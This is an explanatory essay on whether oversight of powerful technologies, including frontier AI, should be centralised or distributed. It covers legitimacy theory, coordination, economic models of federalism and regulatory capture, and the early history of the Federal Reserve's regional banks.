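# Central or distributed oversight of powerful technologies: effects on legitimacy and coordination

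## What does it mean to centralise or distribute oversight, and what counts as legitimacy and coordination?

Overseeing a technology means deciding what its makers and users may do, checking what they do, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Governments oversee nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking, and several are now building similar systems for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Oversight is centralised when one institution has the authority to decide an issue, even if others carry out its decisions, and distributed when several bodies each hold some of that authority. The choice affects whether people accept the overseers' authority and whether the overseers can act together when they need to.

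Most real arrangements fall between fully centralised and fully distributed oversight. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) treats centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) governs most but not all world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

### Who decides what

Lawmakers can divide authority by region, sector or function. Under a regional division, each body oversees one territory, as American states do when they license doctors. Under a sectoral division, each body oversees one industry, so a medicines regulator would oversee diagnostic software and an aviation regulator would oversee autopilots. Under a functional division, each body does one job across every region and industry the system covers. In American aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies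 aircraft and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes.

Authority over a problem is rarely divided cleanly. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in a draft recommendation (ACUS (2012)), described "fragmented delegations", in which different agencies hold the powers needed for different parts of one problem. Specialised agencies bring expertise, but they may work against each other. The division is even less clear between countries, because often no institution has authority over the others. A regime complex is a set of institutions with overlapping membership and rules on one issue and no hierarchy among them.

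Oversight consists of several tasks, and a legislature can centralise some and distribute others, so whether a whole system is central is usually too coarse a question. A hypothetical example is a federation of six provinces that regulates large chemical plants.

| Task | What it involves | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting rules | Writing the standards that every plant must meet | Federal commission |
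| Licensing | Allowing a particular plant to open | Each province |
| Inspecting | Visiting plants and checking their records | Each province |
| Enforcing | Fining or prosecuting an operator | Each province |
| Acting in an emergency | Ordering an immediate shutdown | Federal commission |

In this federation, rules and emergency powers are central and everything else is distributed. A company that fails to get a licence in one province can try another. This is forum shopping, which means choosing the regulator expected to give the most favourable treatment. If the commission took over only licensing, companies could no longer do this, but inspections would stay as uneven as before. If provincial inspectors only gathered facts for the commission to rule on, inspection would count as central too, regardless of who employed the inspectors.

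People often confuse independence with decentralisation. A body is independent if politicians and the firms it regulates cannot dictate its decisions, while decentralisation concerns how many bodies decide. The European Central Bank alone sets monetary policy for the euro area, and Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, judged it more insulated from governments than any national central bank had been, including Germany's Bundesbank. Six provincial ministries, each under its own minister, would be distributed but not independent. As Scharpf points out, the independence of most agencies generally rests on a statute that fixes their purposes and means, and a later legislature can repeal it.

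Confusing the number of regulators with their independence can lead people to misread evidence. Suppose a country splits one ministerial regulator into three and, in the same law, frees all three from the minister's instructions. If accidents then fall, nobody can tell from that alone which change helped.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and perceived legitimacy (which the paper calls "sociological") if people widely believe that it has that right. The paper sets two conditions for the right to rule. The institution's agents must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and the people under those rules must have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere,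 that do not depend on approving of each rule. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she thinks pointless.

Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set this standard below full justice. People disagree about what justice demands, and if everyone withheld support until an institution met their own idea of it, no institution could function. A shared and moderately demanding standard of legitimacy also helps parties coordinate. They may all agree that some regulator is needed but prefer different ones, and the standard gives them moral grounds for supporting the same one. If many of them come to believe that the institution falls short of the standard, coordination may break down until somebody reforms or replaces the institution.

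A body can have the public's trust without having a good claim to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls a body an effective, or de facto, authority if it claims authority and enough people acquiesce, though it may still lack the right it claims. Under a test proposed by the philosopher Joseph Raz, it has that right only if people are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by judging for themselves. A chemical regulator whose inspectors know less than the plants' own engineers could fail this test even if public trust in it is high.

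How people form such beliefs is part of the explanation. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *A Theory of Elite Influence and Popular Legitimacy*, start from the observation that citizens know little about international organisations and so rely on what politicians, campaigners and the organisations themselves tell them. Trust formed this way may reflect the messenger more than the institution. A hostile campaign can also turn people against an institution with a sound claim to legitimacy.

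Not everyone accepts so sharp a split. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, which makes those beliefs part of the standard. Even on his view, a high trust rating is not enough to make a regulator legitimate, because people may trust it without knowing that its record falls short of their own standards.

### Input, output and throughput

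According to Scharpf, beliefs about legitimacy lead people to comply with decisions they dislike, even when they could easily escape the penalty. The more a decision affects life, liberty, property or deeply held values, the stronger the justification it needs. He argues that in modern Western societies this justification takes two main forms: input legitimacy, which rests on trust that government responds to the preferences of the governed, and output legitimacy, which rests on trust that its policies solve their common problems.

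Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy to input and output legitimacy. It concerns how officials make and carry out decisions, the stage between input and output. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, lists five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Efficacy here means competent, efficient administration, so a well-run process can still produce a policy that fails.

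Schmidt argues that good results and wide participation can each make up for a lack of the other, but that good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, and bad procedure damages both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements and gave its opponents another reason to call the EU undemocratic. Her account implies that an impeccable licensing procedure will not by itself win acceptance for a regulator that nobody had a say in creating and that fails to prevent accidents.

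Each kind of legitimacy requires different evidence. For input legitimacy, researchers can look at who holds votes or seats and how closely decisions follow the wishes of those affected. The obvious measures of output legitimacy are accidents, illness and cost, preferably compared with those in a similar place with different oversight. For throughput legitimacy, researchers can examine published reasons, appeals, waiting times and lists of those consulted. They can use this evidence to judge normative legitimacy only if they also have a standard for how much participation or safety is enough.

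Researchers measure perceived legitimacy by asking people about their beliefs or observing their behaviour. Dellmuth and Tallberg distinguish surveys that ask whether an institution meets criteria such as fairness, whether people have confidence in it, whether they would defer to it, or some combination of these. They prefer to measure confidence, because a researcher who defines legitimacy as a belief in fair procedures cannot then test whether fair procedures produce legitimacy, since the measure already includes the supposed cause. But a confidence score does not show why people are confident. *Triangulating the Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2023), a review of this research, therefore recommends studying public argument and political action, such as protests or a state's withdrawal, alongside surveys. The choice of whom to survey also matters, because *The Elite–Citizen Gap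 in International Organization Legitimacy*, by Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, found that the beliefs of elites and ordinary citizens differ.

### Coordination, and how to see it

Coordination is the ability of bodies to share information, apply compatible rules and act together in time. In a summary of work by the political scientist B. Guy Peters, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) distinguishes negative coordination, in which each organisation takes account of the others' decisions and tries to avoid conflict, from positive coordination, in which they go further and look for joint solutions. It would be negative coordination if none of the six provinces licensed a plant upwind of a neighbour's town, and positive coordination if they planned a common evacuation route.

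Four signs make coordination visible from outside.

- Consistent decisions: two bodies that receive the same file reach compatible results.
- Shared information: a fault that one inspector finds reaches every other body that licenses the same equipment, and it is possible to count the days.
- Speed: little time passes between a warning and a binding decision.
- Joint action in a crisis: orders that different bodies issue on the same day fit together. Behnke and Petersohn note that crises make the need for coordination more acute, and rehearsals can test for it before a real one.

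The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, is an example of inconsistency in international environmental policy. It encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The parties eventually amended the treaty. Cihon and colleagues suggest watching for such conflicts between institutions, for deliberate efforts to work together, and for whether any institution takes up problems that none yet covers.

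These signs of coordination can conflict. Six bodies that must all agree before acting will be consistent but may act late. A single body is almost bound to be consistent, but it can make the same mistake everywhere. Peters (2020) warns in *The challenge of policy coordination* that coordination sometimes harms important policy goals. Good coordination is therefore evidence that overseers can act together, but the quality of what they do has to be judged separately.

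Coordination does not require a common superior. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe how American agencies coordinate through formal agreements, duties to consult one another and joint policymaking. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily, with no formal requirement from Congress or the president.

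### Training compute and model release

Governments have paid particular attention to two points in the life of an AI model. The first is training, which can be measured by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for standard language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk. Compute is a convenient way to identify frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, because developers can estimate it before training begins and very large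 training runs need many specialised chips, whose supply Cihon and colleagues described in 2020 as highly concentrated. But it is only a proxy, because it measures the effort that went into a model and not the harm the model could do.

Model release, the second point, means making a trained model available outside its developer, either through a service or by publishing its weights, the file of learned parameters. Before release, the developer can test, fix or withhold the model. Afterwards, it can change or withdraw a service, but it cannot recall published weights that others have copied. Rules on release do not cover a developer's internal use of a model. The two points also lend themselves to different divisions of authority, because each data centre is in a particular territory, while hospitals, banks and software firms may all use a released model at once.

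### What past cases can show

Much of the evidence on central and distributed oversight comes from comparing institutions, but there are few institutions compared with the number of possible designs. If each of the five tasks can go to one body or be split by region, sector or function, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible designs, even without considering whether the bodies are independent. A handful of central banks and nuclear agencies can cover only a small share of these, and any two that differ in structure will nearly always differ in many other ways.

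These designs were also not assigned at random. Cihon and colleagues recount that negotiators gave the Paris climate agreement few binding obligations so that the United States could join with the president's approval, without a Senate vote. They make a similar point about the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which are all central and powerful and were created with American support. These institutions' strength may reflect that support more than their structure.

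The records also show how an oversight design fails better than how often it works, because an explosion leads to an inquiry and a long report, whereas an explosion that an inspector prevented may leave one line in a logbook. Following one institution through a reform avoids some of these problems, because its country and industry stay the same. But reforms tend to come just after a disaster, and the years after an unusually bad year would probably look better under any design.

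## When does theory favour one body, and when several?

Comparing one overseer with several is cleaner in theory than in the records of real institutions, because an economist can model a change in who decides while holding everything else fixed, then work out who does better and why. Such models leave out a great deal. The history of treaties is a useful starting point because states have tried both arrangements, and their experience gives some idea of what a model should include.

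### Six considerations from the history of treaties

Cihon and colleagues drew on trade, environmental and security agreements to identify six considerations for deciding whether to centralise the international governance of AI. In their view, two favour a central body, two count against it, and two can go either way depending on the body's design.

One argument for centralisation is that a single body can have more political power. The main example is the WTO, whose rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of a clash. Environmental treaties have no such central body. Their secretariats need not give way to the UN Environment Programme when their work overlaps, and turf wars and contradictory policies have followed. The WTO example is good evidence that a central body has influence, but it doesn't show that the influence does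 good, since some of the trade measures negotiators dropped might have protected the environment.

Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. Each of the hundreds of environmental agreements has its own meetings and reporting duties, and many have their own staff. Poorer countries and campaign groups cannot afford to take part in all of them. This consideration relies on the fewest assumptions of the six, since it mostly concerns travel budgets and salaries.

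One argument against a central body is that it can be slow and brittle. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, 19 countries took 8 months in 1947 to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, whereas the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to agree a cut of 38 per cent. The tariff comparison is limited evidence against centralisation, because both sets of talks took place under the same agreement and differed in the number of parties and the agenda, which by the 1980s included services and intellectual property. A large negotiation about how to link several separate bodies would also be slow.

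Cihon and colleagues call an institution brittle if it may fail to adapt to a change it did not foresee, or fall under the influence of those it regulates. For example, the International Labour Organization found it very hard in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules and who takes part. If a central body fails, everything in its charge suffers, whereas separate institutions fail completely only if they all fail together. They concede that brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation. Founders can schedule renegotiations in advance, or write sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless members renew it.

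The other argument against centralisation is the trade-off between breadth and depth. An agreement can seldom have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators accepted looser rules in the Paris Agreement to bring in the United States, which later left. Smaller agreements sometimes bring in countries that would refuse a comprehensive one. Some scholars credit the American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate with getting non-binding pledges from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

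Forum shopping, or moving negotiations to a more favourable body, could help or hurt. Developed countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. When talks on conventional weapons stalled, campaigners against landmines and some sympathetic governments likewise went elsewhere and produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the mines. Most successful moves of this kind have had the support of the United States, so the freedom to change venue benefits most those who already have power.

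The need to coordinate policy can also favour either one body or several. A single body gives states one place to settle conflicts between rules. Separate bodies can also organise themselves, as the GATT and many regional and sectoral trade treaties did when they gradually came together in the WTO. That took decades, and for many of those years states chose whichever forum suited them or did nothing. Supporters of "polycentric" governance, in which many centres of authority work side by side, reply that several bodies can try different policies and learn from each other's mistakes.

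*Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), by the same three researchers, applied these trade-offs to machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and still concluded that the outcome would depend on the exact design of a central institution. That is sensible advice, but a government can't act on it without knowing how much each consideration matters in its own case. Formal models are narrower but more definite. They show the conditions under which one arrangement beats another.

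### Local rules against a uniform rule

The classic argument for local rules is the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates set out in 1972. Suppose a central government must provide the same level of a public service everywhere, that it saves no money by doing so, and that no region's choice affects people in another region. Then people will be at least as well off if each region has the level that suits it. If regions want different levels, any uniform level is wrong for somebody, and if they all want the same level, separate rules do no harm.

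The theorem does not apply when there are spillovers, meaning benefits or costs that one region's choice brings to residents of another. A town that builds a park for its own residents will spend too little if people from the next town also use it. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reviews half a century of work on this problem. It reports that in 2003 the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared the gain from fitting a service to local wishes with the loss from spillovers. They found that local provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong.

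Some evidence suggests that regions use their freedom as the theorem supposes. Agrawal and colleagues cite a Norwegian reform in which the government relaxed its instructions on how local authorities should divide their grants between services. Spending then began to follow the characteristics of the local population. A study of Bolivia found something similar when the central government gave localities larger grants and more say over investment.

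A small example shows how the weights work for safety standards. Two regions each have to set one. The first would ideally have a standard of 2 and the second a standard of 6. Each region loses the square of the distance between its actual standard and its ideal. There is also a cost to having different standards, perhaps because firms must build two versions of a product, and this cost is the square of the gap between the standards multiplied by a weight, w. If s₁ and s₂ are the two standards, then

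total loss = (s₁ − 2)² + (s₂ − 6)² + w(s₁ − s₂)².

When w = 1 and each region sets its ideal standard, neither is dissatisfied with its own rule, but the gap between the standards is 4, which gives a loss of 16. If a central body sets a uniform standard of 4, there is no gap, and each region is 2 away from its ideal, so the loss is 4 + 4 = 8. The uniform standard is therefore better. Standards of about 3.33 and 4.67 would be better still, because each region would be 1.33 from its ideal and the gap would also be 1.33. Each of the three terms would then be about 1.78, for a total loss of 5.33.

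A smaller weight on the gap, w, reverses the ranking of the separate and uniform standards. Separate standards produce a loss of 16w and the uniform standard always produces a loss of 8, so the two are equal at w = ½. At w = ¼, the loss from separate standards is only 4. Moving the two ideals further apart would increase both losses without changing the ranking, because both grow with the square of the distance. In this example, the ranking therefore depends only on w.

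Regions that act alone in this way ignore the gap completely, which would be foolish if they bear part of the loss it causes. Suppose each bears half of that loss. At w = 1, the first region would then move up to 3 and the second down to 5 without being instructed to, and the total loss would be 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, which is lower than under the uniform standard.

| Weight on the gap (w) | Regions ignore the gap | One uniform standard | Each region bears half the gap's cost | Best pair of standards |
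| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¼ | 4 | 8 | 2.88 | 2.67 |
| ½ | 8 | 8 | 4.44 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 7.68 | 7.11 |

The values in the column for regions that share the cost stay below 8 however large w becomes. This is an instance of a more general result in *Coordination in heterogeneous federal systems* (Loeper, 2011), which studied federations whose members all want some harmonisation but disagree about its direction. Loeper found that when the costs of poor coordination fall on the members symmetrically, separate choice beats centralisation no matter how large those costs are or how much the members disagree.

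It matters a great deal how the two regions share the loss from the gap. Suppose it all falls on the first region. The second then has no reason to move from 6. At w = 1 the first region moves up to 4 and the total loss is 8, the same as under the uniform standard. At w = 4 the total loss is 12.8, clearly worse than under the uniform standard. Many hazards are one-sided in this way. For example, a province whose chemical plants stand upwind of a neighbour's towns bears little of the harm that its own lax rules cause.

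A central body could respond to such a problem without setting the standards itself. Oates proposed matching grants, under which the central government pays a share of local spending that rises with the size of the spillover. The equivalent in the example is a charge that makes each region pay the full cost of the gap. The regions would then choose the best pair of standards, 3.33 and 4.67 when w = 1. The central body would only need to know the cost of the gap and have the power to collect the charge, not know what either region wanted.

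So far, a central rule has meant a uniform one, as in Oates's definition. But a central regulator can set one limit for cities and another for the countryside. If it also knew what people in each region wanted and cared equally about both regions, it would choose the best pair of limits, and no arrangement of separate regulators could do better. There is therefore a case for several bodies only if the central body has to set a uniform rule, knows too little about what people want, or is not impartial between regions.

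A central body may favour one region. In one version of Besley and Coate's model, a central legislature can set different levels in two regions, but a representative chosen at random from one of them decides for both. If there are no spillovers, the other region gets nothing. In the two-region example, a central body that served only the first region would set both standards at 2, which would close the gap but leave the second region 4 away from its ideal, a loss of 16. At w = 1 that is as bad as if both regions had ignored the gap. Even when the centre could vary its rules, Besley and Coate still concluded that, in general, it is better to centralise once spillovers pass a critical level.

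### What a central body can find out

The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that a firm with many units needs a managerial hierarchy to coordinate them. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) asked whether this is still true when unit managers know things that headquarters does not. Their model has the same squared losses as the two-region example, but each unit's ideal standard is a local condition that only its manager observes. Either the two managers send each other messages and then each sets one standard, or both send messages to an impartial headquarters, which sets both standards.

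The messages are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that sending them carries no penalty and the recipient cannot check them. Managers also favour their own units, and the model represents this bias as the weight each manager gives to their own unit's losses. A manager with a weight of ½ cares equally about both units, and one with a weight of 1 cares only about their own.

Managers exaggerate under both arrangements. When headquarters decides, it moves each standard towards a compromise, so a manager whose condition is high has a reason to report that it is even higher. When the two managers decide separately, each exaggerates to pull the other's standard closer to what they want. Because the recipients know this, they can rely only on rough statements such as "fairly high", which become rougher as the temptation to exaggerate grows.

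Managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters at least counts their unit's losses in full. But the difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important. In an example calculated from the formulas of Alonso and colleagues, each manager puts a weight of 0.6 on their own unit, the average condition is 0, and one manager's true condition is 10. With a weight of 1 on the gap between the units' decisions, this manager would like headquarters to believe the condition is 10.9 and the other manager to believe it is 13.0. With a weight of 10, the figures are 11.8 and 12.1. The higher weight leads headquarters to impose a firmer compromise, which gives the manager more reason to exaggerate to it. It also makes the other manager keener to listen, so they need less persuading.

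The main result is that headquarters does better than separate units only when managers strongly favour their own units and coordination is very important. If each manager puts a weight of less than 17/28 (about 0.61) on their own unit, separate units do better however important coordination is. Separate units also do better at any level of bias if coordination matters little enough. The losses below come from the same formulas, on a scale where 1 is the loss from setting both standards at the average and ignoring local conditions.

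| Weight on the gap | Manager's weight on its own unit | Loss with separate units | Loss with headquarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.348 | 0.351 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.411 | 0.385 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.097 |

When the gap has a weight of 1, separate units do about 1 per cent better than headquarters if managers are fairly unselfish, but about 7 per cent worse if managers are completely selfish. A designer who thinks the two cases equally likely should therefore choose headquarters.

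The condition on bias is also demanding. A manager that puts a weight of 17/28 on its own unit puts 11/28 on the other, so it counts the other unit's losses at about 65 per cent of its own. At that weight, a national regulator would treat 100 injuries abroad as seriously as 65 at home. Some might, but their voters and ministers give them little reason to.

Companies can change what managers care about. Before 1918, General Motors gave division managers a share of their own division's profits, so some could gain by acting against the company's interests. It later based bonuses on the whole company's profits as well. In 1923 Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, set up a technical committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while the managers kept their authority. Sloan wrote that the bonus plan had done almost as much as the system of coordination to make decentralisation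 work. BP's exploration division, which had nearly 50 partly independent units in the early 1990s, also combined discussion groups with changes to pay and promotion. These are anecdotes about successful firms, and Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that tested their predictions.

The result is weaker when the units differ. If one unit decides before the other, or has a greater need for coordination, headquarters does better at any level of bias once coordination is important enough. Below that point, separate units still do better when bias is slight. Differences in size have much the same effect, but a very large difference can remove the separate units' advantage even when bias is slight.

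The answer also depends on whether headquarters can commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the model it can't, which is why managers exaggerate to it. If it could commit fully, a central body would never do worse than separate ones, because it could promise to do whatever they would have done. Real regulators are somewhere in between. A published formula that turns test results into limits is a partial commitment, and inspectors who can check reports don't have to take them on trust. Partial commitment and verification both strengthen the case for a central body.

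### Is one body easier to capture?

A central body that starts out impartial may later be captured, meaning that those it regulates control it or have undue influence over it. Cihon and colleagues gave reasons to expect capture under either arrangement. A single body gives lobbyists a single target, which makes lobbying cheaper. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, for example, critics accused the World Health Organization of giving in to undue corporate influence. With several bodies, powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every forum, while smaller parties cannot.

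Both arguments are sound because they concern different people's costs. Dividing one regulator into six makes lobbying more expensive for a chemical company, but it also makes opposing the company more expensive for a residents' association. If the company can afford staff to deal with all six regulators and the association can afford staff for only one, the other five will hear only from the company.

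Advocacy groups that challenge a proposed rule are a check on regulatory capture. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, considered a regulator who may identify with the industry, and a public hearing at which advocacy groups can try to change the proposed rule. The value of the hearing depends on how effective those groups are as watchdogs. If they have too few people to monitor several bodies, centralisation may protect the public better.

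Regions, like firms, can capture a central body. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Eckhard Janeba and John Wilson in which some regions gain control of central decisions and favour themselves in public spending. Janeba and Wilson weigh this waste against the waste caused when regions compete by cutting taxes. In their model, it may be best for the centre to provide some services and the regions to provide the rest.

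Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that dividing regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators may limit each one's ability to make wasteful deals with the firm. Under their assumptions, competition between the regulators makes collusion easier to prevent and improves social welfare.

An invented example shows how dividing information between inspectors can make them easier to keep honest. A plant has faulty wiring and a leaking valve, and either fault, if reported, would force it to close for repairs at a cost of 10. An inspector who knows about both can offer complete silence, which is worth up to 10 to the owner. Suppose instead that one inspector sees only the wiring and another sees only the valve, and that each thinks there is an even chance that the other will report. Silence about the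 wiring now saves the owner 10 only half the time, so it is worth at most 5. A government could keep the wiring inspector honest with a reward or penalty worth a little more than 5, whereas an inspector who knew about both faults would need one worth more than 10.

The advantage would disappear if the two inspectors made their offer together, since they could then sell complete silence just as a single inspector could. It would also disappear if the government acted only when both inspectors reported a fault, because the owner would then need to pay only the cheaper one to stay silent. So the number of regulators matters less than what each can do on its own, including whether a firm needs the approval of one, a majority or all of them.

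Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that splitting regulation between two bodies lowers economic efficiency. It also leaves the firm with less informational rent, which is the extra profit it earns because it knows more about its costs than the regulators do. A government may accept the lower efficiency because it can't fully commit itself to its own later decisions, and separate regulators can make up for some of that weakness.

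The result on coordination is also in tension with the result on capture. Alonso and colleagues found that separate units coordinate well when they share what they know, but inspectors who share everything can also agree on what bribe to demand for their silence. Having them report to each other publicly and in writing could reduce this risk, because watchdogs could read the reports too. This helps only if the reports can safely be made public, which is doubtful when they describe weaknesses in a nuclear plant or a payment system.

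### What the models leave out

In these models, founders choose the best design and set it up without difficulty. In practice, they bargain, and the states with the most to lose may refuse to join. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could become locked in, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". Geopolitics may also be an obstacle, since a central body will not make powerful states give up weapons in which they have a technological lead.

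The largest omission from these models is legitimacy. In the two-region example, a region loses 4 under the uniform standard whether its own legislature voted for the standard or a distant commission imposed it. The models count results, which bear on output legitimacy, but they attach no value to taking part in a decision or to a fair procedure. Leaving these out may be the right choice for two divisions of a car company, but it is much harder to defend for two peoples who disagree about acceptable risk, since each may think it has a right to decide for itself even if it ends up worse off.

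Legitimacy also affects the losses included in the models, because these are calculated as if everyone obeys. Suppose that w = 1 and a well-informed central body orders the best pair of standards, for a loss of 5.33. Left alone, the regions would share the loss from the gap, and the result would be a loss of 6. But if they rejected the central body's authority and quarrelled, each would set its own ideal standard and the loss would be 16. A one-in-sixteen chance of this would cancel the central body's advantage. Legitimacy can also favour the central body, if a region would comply with an institution in which it has a seat but not with an agreement among officials that it had never heard of.

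The other serious omission is irreversible harm. A squared loss treats a standard that is 2 too strict as being as bad as one that is 2 too lax. That might be about right for a product label, but with a dangerous technology, an overly lax rule may allow an accident that no later rule can undo, while an overly strict one delays some benefits until somebody relaxes it. The models also compare only average losses, so they can favour an arrangement with a worse worst case.

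Several of the six considerations matter more or less when harm is irreversible. Slow decisions are mainly an inconvenience if a technology needs approval before it is used, but they are dangerous if it can spread until someone orders a halt. The argument that several bodies are unlikely to fail together favours distributed oversight when an accident in one region leaves the others intact. It doesn't if a single lax regulator can approve a technology that then spreads across every border, because each additional body with the power to approve it adds another chance of that mistake.

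## What do the Federal Reserve and the euro system show about regional central banks?

Central banking offers a rare practical test of these theories. In 1913 the United States set up twelve regional central banks, each with considerable authority over money in its region. In 1935 Congress moved most of that authority to the centre but kept the twelve banks. Historians can therefore compare the same system before and after the change, although it came during the Great Depression, when much else was changing too.

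### Distrust of Wall Street and of Washington

A central bank issues money, lends to commercial banks and influences interest rates. Before the Federal Reserve, the United States had twice set up a central bank, and neither lasted more than 20 years. *Federal Reserve Structure, Economic Ideas, and Monetary and Financial Policy* (Bordo and Prescott, 2019) attributes the opposition to a fear that a central bank would serve either Wall Street or the politicians in Washington. But financial power was concentrated even without a central bank. In the panic of 1907, the financier J. P. Morgan led the rescue, and the Treasury secretary had to travel to New York to see him (Judge and Menand, *Regionalism and the Federal Reserve Banks*, 2025).

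Republicans in Congress proposed a single national association with one interest rate for the whole country. According to *The Twelve Federal Reserve Banks* (Conti-Brown, 2015), private banks would have chosen 42 of the association's 46 directors, directly or indirectly. Democrats preferred several independent reserve banks that could adapt their policies to local conditions. After the Democrats won the elections of 1912, President Woodrow Wilson proposed a compromise: regional banks supervised by a board that the president would appoint. His plan became the Federal Reserve Act of 1913.

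Under the act, commercial banks that joined the system bought stock in the Reserve Bank for their region. They elected six of its nine directors, and the Federal Reserve Board in Washington appointed the other three. The directors chose the Reserve Bank's head, called the governor until 1935. Member banks could not sell their stock, and it paid a fixed dividend, which gave them no claim on the Reserve Bank's remaining profits.

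Each Reserve Bank set its own discount rate, the interest rate it charged member banks for loans, subject to the Board's "review and determination". Each Reserve Bank also had to hold gold worth at least 40 per cent of the notes it issued and 35 per cent of the deposits it held. The Board had no such assets. Wheelock (1997), in *National Monetary Policy by Regional Design*, describes the Board as weak from the start, with vague powers and members who ranked with assistant secretaries in official protocol.

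The Federal Reserve's founders expected the system to need little coordination because they believed in the "real bills" doctrine, which holds that if central banks lend only against sound short-term commercial loans, the money supply will adjust by itself to the needs of trade. In the terms of fiscal federalism, they assumed that spillovers between regions were weak. But regional credit markets were already closely connected, and the Reserve Banks quickly found that they couldn't set their discount rates independently.

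### The disputes, from 1919 to 1933

The Board and the Reserve Banks soon disagreed about who had the final say over discount rates. In November 1919 the Reserve Banks wanted higher rates to protect their gold and slow inflation. The Treasury secretary asked the Board to delay the increases until he had sold new government debt, but the Board sided with the Reserve Banks. In January 1920 it sided with the Treasury and told the New York Reserve Bank what rate to charge.

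A second dispute was over buying government securities, a power whose importance the founders had not foreseen. In 1921 individual Reserve Banks began buying them, mainly to earn enough to cover their expenses. A Reserve Bank pays for securities with newly created money, which adds to commercial banks' reserves and tends to lower interest rates. The purchases therefore affected the whole money market, and the Treasury complained that they made its debt harder to price.

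The Reserve Banks responded by forming a committee of five governors to coordinate these open market operations. The Board had not authorised the committee. In April 1923, by Wheelock's account, the Board replaced it with the Open Market Investment Committee, which had the same five members but was under the Board's supervision. (Bordo and Prescott date this a year earlier.) Benjamin Strong, governor of the New York bank, led both committees, and any Reserve Bank could still refuse to take part in an operation.

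In 1927 Strong met the heads of the British, French and German central banks on Long Island and agreed to lower New York's discount rate, which would help Britain stay on the gold standard. He had not told the Board about the meeting. The Board reluctantly approved the cut and the other Reserve Banks followed, except Chicago, which thought that cheaper credit would encourage inflation or speculation. Chicago lowered its rate only when the Board ordered it to. The Board's economist, Adolph Miller, later blamed Strong's policy for the stock market boom that ended in the crash of 1929. If he was right, Chicago's objection was sound and the Board used its authority to impose a mistaken policy on a Reserve Bank that had opposed it.

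By 1929 everyone in the system wanted to restrain the boom, but they disagreed about how. The Board wanted to stop lending to banks that financed speculation in shares. New York replied that nobody could control what a bank did with borrowed money, and in February it voted to raise its discount rate from 5 to 6 per cent. The Board blocked the increase ten times before allowing it in the summer. After the crash in October, New York bought securities to supply banks with cash, and the Board criticised it for not following the proper procedure. In November the Board refused New York's request to buy more.

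In March 1930 a new committee of all twelve governors replaced the committee of five. Strong had died in 1928, and New York could no longer persuade the others to follow it. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that twelve equals, each responsible for a different region, could agree on "drift and inaction" more easily than on large-scale action. Under pressure from Congress, the system began a large programme of purchases in spring 1932, and the economy began to improve. But some governors worried about their gold reserves, and the purchases stopped when Congress went into recess.

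The most serious failure came during the banking panic of early 1933. Between 1 February and 8 March, the New York bank lost 61 per cent of its gold, while the system as a whole lost 18 per cent. The Chicago bank had plenty of gold but refused to lend New York any. The Board had the legal power to compel a loan but did not use it until 7 March, when it ordered five Reserve Banks to help. By then President Franklin Roosevelt had already declared a bank holiday, which closed the country's banks.

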